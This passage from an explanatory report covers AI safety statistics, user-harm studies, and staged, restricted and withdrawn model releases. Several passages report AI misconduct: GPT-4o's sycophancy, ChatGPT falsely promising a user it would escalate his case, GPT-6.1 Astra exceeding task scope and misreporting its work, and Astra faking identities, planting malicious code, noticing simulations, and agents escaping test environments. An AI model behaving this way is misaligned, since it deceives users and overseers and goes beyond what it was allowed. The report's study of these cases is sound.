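true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose that the detector catches 80 percent of users with signs of psychosis or mania, and that the 0.07 percent is the share of users it flags.

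| Other users wrongly flagged each week | True share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088% | 700,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.025% | 200,000 |

Even a fairly accurate detector could produce the last row. The average user sent about 25 messages a week in July 2025, so if a single flag marked the user, one mistake in 50,000 messages would be enough. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it published neither s nor f with the estimates. It is therefore safer to read the estimate as "hundreds of thousands of people a week" than as 560,000.

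All three estimates count signs of distress, not harm caused by the model. Someone may have been suicidal before opening ChatGPT, and the reply may have persuaded them to call a crisis line. OpenAI correctly points out that distress exists in every society, so many people in a user base of 800 million will be in distress, but this does not show that the chatbot left them no worse off. The estimates can also omit harm, because someone who puts off seeing a doctor on a chatbot's advice may show no distress.

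Usage records could help show whether a chatbot contributed to a user's delusion, because they preserve the order of events. A person who mentions a conspiracy in their first conversation probably already believed in it. If the belief first appears after weeks of flattering replies, there is more reason to suspect that the chatbot contributed, although an illness that began in the same weeks could also explain it.

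### Whether the replies improved

Based on real use, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 percent compared with the version released in August 2025. Separately, clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and an automated test compared the two versions of GPT-5.

| Subject | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies according to clinicians | Replies that passed the automated test, before and after |
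|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

All three measures improved, which is fairly good evidence that the replies came closer to what OpenAI wanted. The size of the improvement is less certain because OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to grade it, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the grader rewards. The clinicians' smaller figures fit that explanation, but the difference could also be due to the comparison with a different model.

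It is also hard to tell from a percentage fall how many bad replies remain, because OpenAI did not publish the starting failure rate for real use. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If 0.05 percent of them contained signs of suicidal thoughts, that was 1.25 million messages a day. A 65 percent fall from a failure rate of 10 percent would leave about 44,000 bad replies a day, while the same fall from 1 percent would leave about 4,400.

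Experts do not always agree on what a poor reply is. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI, and different experts reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

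When two clinicians agree on 75 percent of replies, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on how often they judge replies poor. If each judges half of the replies poor, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.5. If each judges a fifth of them poor, chance agreement is 68 percent and kappa is 0.22. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. Random disagreement is unlikely to have created an improvement of 39 to 52 percent, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

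No newer public estimates of the three shares of users appear to exist. If the shares had stayed the same while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, about 840,000 people a week would now show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. But the users have changed since then, and OpenAI cautioned that later measurements may not be comparable. Its newer figures, such as those from its deployment simulations, mostly concern the model's replies. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI has also released a first report on teenagers' use.

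### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Anthropic has studied a less visible harm, in which people let a chatbot distort their beliefs, values or decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated, privacy-preserving methods to examine about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and graded each by its potential to cause such a distortion.

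| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe potential | Approximate cases in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's theory that someone is persecuting them, declare that their partner is manipulative, or write a message to the partner which the user sends unchanged. Milder potential for harm was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

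The rarest rate is based on 250 cases, so chance alone would produce an error of only about 12 percent. Mistakes by the grading model probably matter more. The study also measured potential rather than confirmed harm, because Anthropic seldom learns what someone does after closing the chat.

These rates are per conversation, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which are shares of users in a week. If people have ten conversations a week on average, a rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations means that at most 0.8 percent of users have a severe conversation in a given week. The share would be much lower if the same few people had most of the severe conversations.

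Users tended to rate the potentially distorting conversations more favourably than others. When users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgements or used its words, their ratings fell below average, and some expressed regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings. A developer that relies on ratings to find harm would therefore miss some of the worst cases, and one that trains on ratings could make them more common.

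Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear from the study. Claude may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal matters or to rate those conversations.

### What threat reports show about misuse

Developers publish threat reports about people they catch misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. The accounts originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

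Such reports show how an operation worked and whether the model mattered much to it, but they are a poor measure of how common misuse is. If a developer bans twice as many accounts this year, misuse may have doubled, or the investigators may have become better at finding it. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, which OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* puts at 126,597 between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. That total shows that the problem is large, but not what share of it OpenAI detects.

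Agencies that observe attacks from the victims' side can fill part of this gap. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. A developer has no records of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, and resold access hides the real user. If developers detect less misuse, it could therefore be because attackers have moved elsewhere. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

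### How many conversations people can review

OpenAI uses automated systems to find possible threats of violence but relies on people to judge the context, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known material flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer reads the exchange and any relevant history, then dismisses the flag, bans the user or passes the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others.

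OpenAI has not said how many people review disturbing chats. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

If 0.15 percent of 1.2 billion weekly users each had one conversation a week that needed reading, the company would have about 257,000 conversations to review each day. A reviewer who takes three minutes per conversation can read about 140 in a seven-hour day. The company would therefore need roughly 1,800 reviewers on duty every day, without allowing for false alarms or second opinions.

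Even a small shortage of reviewers causes long delays, because unread cases accumulate. If 10,000 flags arrive each day and the team can handle 9,000, the backlog reaches 30,000 after a month, and a new flag waits more than three days. After a year, it waits about 40 days. Reading the most urgent cases first helps if the automated ranking is right. When someone plans to act the same night, a review the next day is too late, so the model's immediate reply matters more than the reviewer's decision.

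OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every 6 million weekly users. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A rise in referrals could mean more dangerous users or a lower threshold for reporting them. OpenAI has a strong reason to lower its threshold after its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police to a banned account linked to the Tumbler Ridge attack (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*).

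A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and barred him from approaching the boy. His lawyer denies the charge and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but investigators need both sides of a conversation to judge what someone meant.

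OpenAI says it may notify parents when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. Chakarian's article is about a report that these safeguards failed to alert parents.

Users who try to report a problem through a chatbot may not reach anyone. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had convinced that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to Brooks. Running these tools on real conversations and acting on the results could have helped in this case.

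### Who should have access to the data

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, covering violence and other safety issues. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as the number of banned accounts or the number of referrals by country. Without such a commitment, a company can leave out a figure when that figure gets worse.

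Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that researchers cannot rely on companies to grant access to data voluntarily. Belli gives examples from social media: Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, Twitter began charging academics high fees for data in 2023, and Meta closed a public monitoring tool in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Researchers can ask people to donate their chats, but donors may differ from other users, and someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to volunteer.

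One proposal is a legal right of access, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers studying large online platforms. Another is compulsory outside audits. Belli compares such audits with food safety, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take their own samples. For a chatbot, an auditor could work on the company's own computers, choosing the definitions, drawing a random sample and measuring the grader's mistakes. The auditor would leave with counts and error rates rather than conversations. This would address the main weakness of OpenAI's estimates, that nobody outside the company can check them.

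Shared monitoring would help companies detect people who switch services after a ban. Companies already cooperate against child abuse by comparing digital fingerprints of known images, so they don't have to share the images themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools* announced another detection tool in November 2026 and stressed coordination between organisations. Fingerprinting is harder to apply to conversations, because two people can describe the same plan in different words. Companies could instead share details of banned accounts, but one company's mistake might then exclude an innocent person from all of their services.

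Incident databases collect failures so that other developers can learn from them, and some laws now require companies to report serious incidents. Public databases built from news reports over-represent dramatic cases and miss harms that nobody connects to a chatbot. They also don't record how often each model was used, so a model with ten reported incidents may be safer than one with five. A database is much more informative when developers also report how many people used the model and how hard they looked for problems.

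The main objection to studying usage data is privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, often because they think nobody will read what they write. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Each additional auditor or partner company with access to such text creates another way for it to leak.

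Stored conversations can be used for purposes other than safety. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Belli also worries about advertising, since ChatGPT already shows ads to some users. If people in distress expect a stranger to read their messages or call the police, some will stop asking for help, and the measured rate of suicidal messages will fall even though nobody is safer.

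These objections are strong against sharing raw conversations but much weaker against publishing summary figures. OpenAI could publish its detectors' error rates, the number of reviewers and the typical delay before a review without revealing anything about any user. Publishing detailed detection rules could help attackers avoid notice, but the company could show them to an auditor in confidence.

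## Cases of staged, restricted, corrected and withdrawn releases

Individual cases can show what a company knew when it decided to release, restrict or withdraw a model. Usage figures show how often something goes wrong, but they seldom show this. The cases are a skewed sample because a banned account makes the news when its owner kills someone, but not when no harm follows.

### GPT-2 and structured access

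OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes how the company published the smallest version in February and one with 355 million parameters in May. OpenAI held back versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters while it and outside partners looked for misuse. They found very little, and OpenAI had released all four sizes within nine months.

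This result does not show whether the caution was necessary, because GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI released a larger model at each stage, whereas a modern staged release increases the number of users. Because anyone could keep a copy of each version, OpenAI could use what it learned from one stage to change the next, but it could not reverse a release.

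A staged release can also fail because of a leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or years.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to the alternative of keeping the model on the developer's computers, where users send requests and receive answers but never hold the model itself. The developer has to limit what people can do with the system and stop them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. ChatGPT and Claude work this way, which is why their developers can still change or withdraw a model after release.

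### The kinds of deployment correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible changes into five kinds. It was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and takes much of its approach from how security teams respond to cyberattacks.

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block some people, or admit only approved ones | Ban an account with a history of misuse |
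| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts, users or connected applications | Slow the production of misinformation |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's memory or reduce its autonomy | Block computer code that looks like malware |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications or cut off tools | Bar the model from controlling self-driving cars |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Remove a model whose filters no longer work |

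A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario, people use AI agents to run a political destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The company responds by capping prompts per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. To respond quickly, a developer needs to decide beforehand who has the authority to act, what triggers a correction and what customers will use instead.

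Shutting a model down is the most disruptive option. It can break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries people could die. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more people came to depend on them. Microsoft had removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had removed its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for many people to rely on either.

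### GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its replies on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

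A simplified example with two signals shows how that can happen:

total score = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user ratings

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight, w, of 0.8 and the user score has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.50. If w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.62. The order switches when w falls below 0.5, so several small reductions in w can have little visible effect until one more takes it below that point.

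Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no pre-launch test for it and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. It launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns.

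The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

If OpenAI had stopped the rollout at 1 percent of users for those five days, the update would have reached at most about 5 million people. But OpenAI had already run a small trial, which made the update look better because flattery raises the ratings that the trial measured. A staged release protects users only if someone measures the harm in question. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user metrics look good.

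The rollback could fix only the problems the update had introduced, and the restored version, which OpenAI described as more balanced, could still reinforce a user's delusions. Over three weeks in May 2025, after the rollback, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, that the world's fate was in his hands. Brooks later sued OpenAI. His case can't show how often such delusions occur.

Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was harder. OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which would be 800,000 people if the total was 800 million.

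The protests fit the prediction by O'Brien and colleagues that dependence makes withdrawal harder, and the randomised trials in which warmer chatbots increased attachment. They are poor evidence that GPT-4o was good for the people who protested, because someone dependent on a chatbot would also object to losing it. A sudden withdrawal can still hurt those people, so the two weeks' notice in 2026 was better than the overnight change of 2025, although it was short for someone who talks to a model every day.

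### The Tumbler Ridge account

The Tumbler Ridge case involved a decision about a single user, unlike the GPT-4o update, which reached hundreds of millions of people. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations describing gun violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk to others.

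On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the ChatGPT account linked to the B.C. mass shooter, and some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm critical of OpenAI, and it was summarising press reports. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. The company also argued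 that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology policy. Blocking an account is the mildest correction in O'Brien and colleagues' list, and it works best against people who need that account, such as a spammer with thousands of followers. Someone who can open another account in a few minutes loses little. The ban may have made the danger harder to see, if OpenAI's reviewers did not connect her other accounts with the banned one.

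Canadian ministers met OpenAI later in February and called the meeting disappointing. Two days later, OpenAI told the government that it had changed its rules and would now refer the June 2025 account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. After that change, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026.

Knowing what happened in February makes it hard to judge the June decision fairly. Suppose police visited the owner of every account banned for violent conversations, that one in 5,000 of those owners would otherwise carry out an attack, and that a visit prevents half of those attacks. Police would then make 10,000 visits for each attack they prevent. Some people would think that worthwhile to prevent an attack that kills eight, but a visit can also frighten a teenager who was writing fiction, or end badly for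 someone in a mental health crisis. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true ratio, because the company has not published how many accounts it bans for violence or what their owners went on to do.

The employees' disagreement may be more useful than the flag, since most flagged accounts presumably do not lead several trained reviewers to ask for a call to the police. A company could require an outside second opinion whenever reviewers disagree, which would add far fewer cases than lowering the threshold for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers also put aside the doubts of people who had looked closely. Two cases that ended badly are not enough to show that such doubts are usually right, but OpenAI could check its own records to find out.

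### Project Glasswing and two versions of one model

Anthropic restricted a model before anyone had misused it. In April 2026, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public and instead gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The aim was to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as capable.

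One of the flaws had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic reported these flaws privately, and the maintainers fixed them before it published the details. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

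By June, about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026). The early results show that the model was useful to defenders, but not how many attacks the programme prevented, since attackers might never have found most of those flaws.

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and approved Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. This gave ordinary users most of the model's abilities two months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for them. Outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, but the new restriction depended on Fable 5's classifiers, and anyone who got past them could use some of the abilities Anthropic meant to reserve for its partners.

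In October, Anthropic replaced the single group of partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. Having more levels lets a company match access to need. For example, a small firm that tests its clients' networks may need fewer blocked requests but not all of the model's abilities.

### How much time restricted access buys

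Keeping an ability from attackers helps only until they can get it elsewhere. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so it is unclear from their estimates whether the gap has started to widen again.

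Six to seven months after Glasswing's launch is October or November 2026, so attackers may already be able to download a model close to Mythos Preview. It could also take longer, because an average lag may not apply to a model that was an unusually large advance.

Defenders can't use the whole lag, since a flaw stays open until users install the repair:

time to spare = lag − (time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time for users to install it)

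If a partner finds a flaw after 4 weeks, the maintainers need 10 weeks to fix it, and most users install the update within another 8, the whole process takes 22 weeks. Defenders then finish 6 weeks early if the lag is six and a half months (about 28 weeks), but 5 weeks late if it is four months (about 17 weeks). Owners who update their equipment once a year, as many factories do, miss both deadlines.

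Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet shipped them to users. For such flaws, the time available is the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, however far behind open-weight models are. Shortening that gap may therefore do more good than another month of restricted access.

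With open-weight models, there is also no company that can refuse a dangerous customer. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that arguments over who may use Mythos no longer matter much.

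Restricting a model still gives defenders useful time. Half a year is enough to repair widely used software that updates itself, and defenders get a new head start with each new closed model. But the head start helps little if they do not use it, and it is shortest for the hospitals and utilities that update slowest. Restricting a model is therefore not enough unless the developer also pays for repairs.

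### The US government's order of June 2026

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them. On 12 June, it received an order to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans as well. Fortune called the order the government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations.

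The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. This turned out to be the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could produce the same demonstration.

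Those tests come from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. However, the Commerce Department's testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. There is no public evidence that anyone used the technique in an attack.

The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security companies that had been using the models for defence and lost access because of a concern about attacks.

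Better preparation would have narrowed the correction. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies keep a list of approved customers who can retain access when they have to cut off everyone else. If Anthropic had verified some users' nationality in advance, those users could have kept working. The case also shows that a government can end hundreds of millions of people's access to a model within hours, which would be valuable in a real emergency.

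Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop almost all new releases. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wants a process set by law, with published reasons. With several other companies, it has since started to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
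- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would help officials explain a decision like the one in June, but the companies that sell these models should not write the scale alone.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

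OpenAI voluntarily slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it told Axios that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's safety framework, "critical" means the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

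OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September. A limited set of organisations got it first and paying customers soon after, but OpenAI restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. These details come from Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

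The two faults are worse together, because a supervisor can correct an agent that exceeds its instructions and admits it, but may never learn of the problem if the agent hides what it did.

OpenAI announced that it was stopping the release a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson doubts that OpenAI was only seeking publicity, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI gave up the release without being ordered to, which simple models of a race between AI companies would not predict. However, it plans to build later versions on the same base model, so it gave up a few weeks or months of sales rather than its whole investment.

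GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale, had related problems. On the day OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, AISI reported that in simulations Astra had created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

If OpenAI compares each new model only with the last one, it can keep safety from getting worse without ever reaching an adequate level. An outsider cannot tell from this case whether the company also has a fixed minimum standard, or how many models with borderline results it has released.

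### Objections to restricted release

Restricted access favours organisations that are already strong. Glasswing's named partners were large American companies and the Linux Foundation. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. A rural hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody scans the hospital's own booking system. Anthropic has tried to reduce the inequality with credits, donations and wider eligibility. Defenders outside the United States depend on these measures and, since June, also on the US government's permission.

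A second worry is that a few developers decide who may use the most powerful tools. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the company made the decision itself, because the next company under pressure may choose differently. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access. Anthropic suggests that an independent body might be the best long-term home for work like Glasswing.

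Giving a government the decision does not by itself solve this, as the unexplained order in June showed. A board with published criteria and a right of appeal would be slower than a chief executive or a minister. That delay is acceptable for deciding who gets early access, which can wait a week, but an emergency shutdown has to be ordered by someone who can act the same evening and justify it afterwards.

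A model held back from the public still runs inside the company, where staff may give it access to source code and computing power that no customer would get. The public also cannot report its faults. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

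OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment test before its own staff may use them. It also isolates them more strictly, encrypts saved copies and monitors everything they do, including their written reasoning. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders have little way to check that they work. Jackson reports that when OpenAI's agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. With GPT-4o, public complaints helped reveal the fault within two days. A model that only employees use needs some substitute for those complaints, such as outside inspectors with access to the logs and a duty to report incidents even when no customer was involved.

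## Laws that add duties as a developer or service grows

California requires the largest AI developers, but not smaller ones, to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use. Many recent AI laws also place more duties on larger developers or services, because harm grows with reach and large companies can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. Some laws measure size by the computing power used to train a model, and others by the developer's revenue or the number of users. A law can also regulate a particular type of use, such as companionship, regardless of size.

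The table compares the main laws that depend on size.

| Law | Trigger | Date in force | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
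| EU Digital Services Act (largest services) | 45 million monthly users in the EU | January 2027 for ChatGPT | Yearly risk assessment, independent audit, data for researchers | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
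| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | January 2027 | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Training compute

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for models whose abilities or reach could harm society as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition). A developer can contest this by showing that its model lacks the abilities that would make it a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Otherwise, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model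 against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins, so the duties can apply before anyone uses the model. The 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* defended the approach but recommended that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

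The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold and designate a model that falls below it. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for designation, two of which concern reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also considers the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

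A popular model can easily reach ten thousand businesses. That alone does not make it a systemic risk, because *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria. The compute threshold applies automatically, but the criteria for reach matter only if the European Commission chooses to act.

### Revenue

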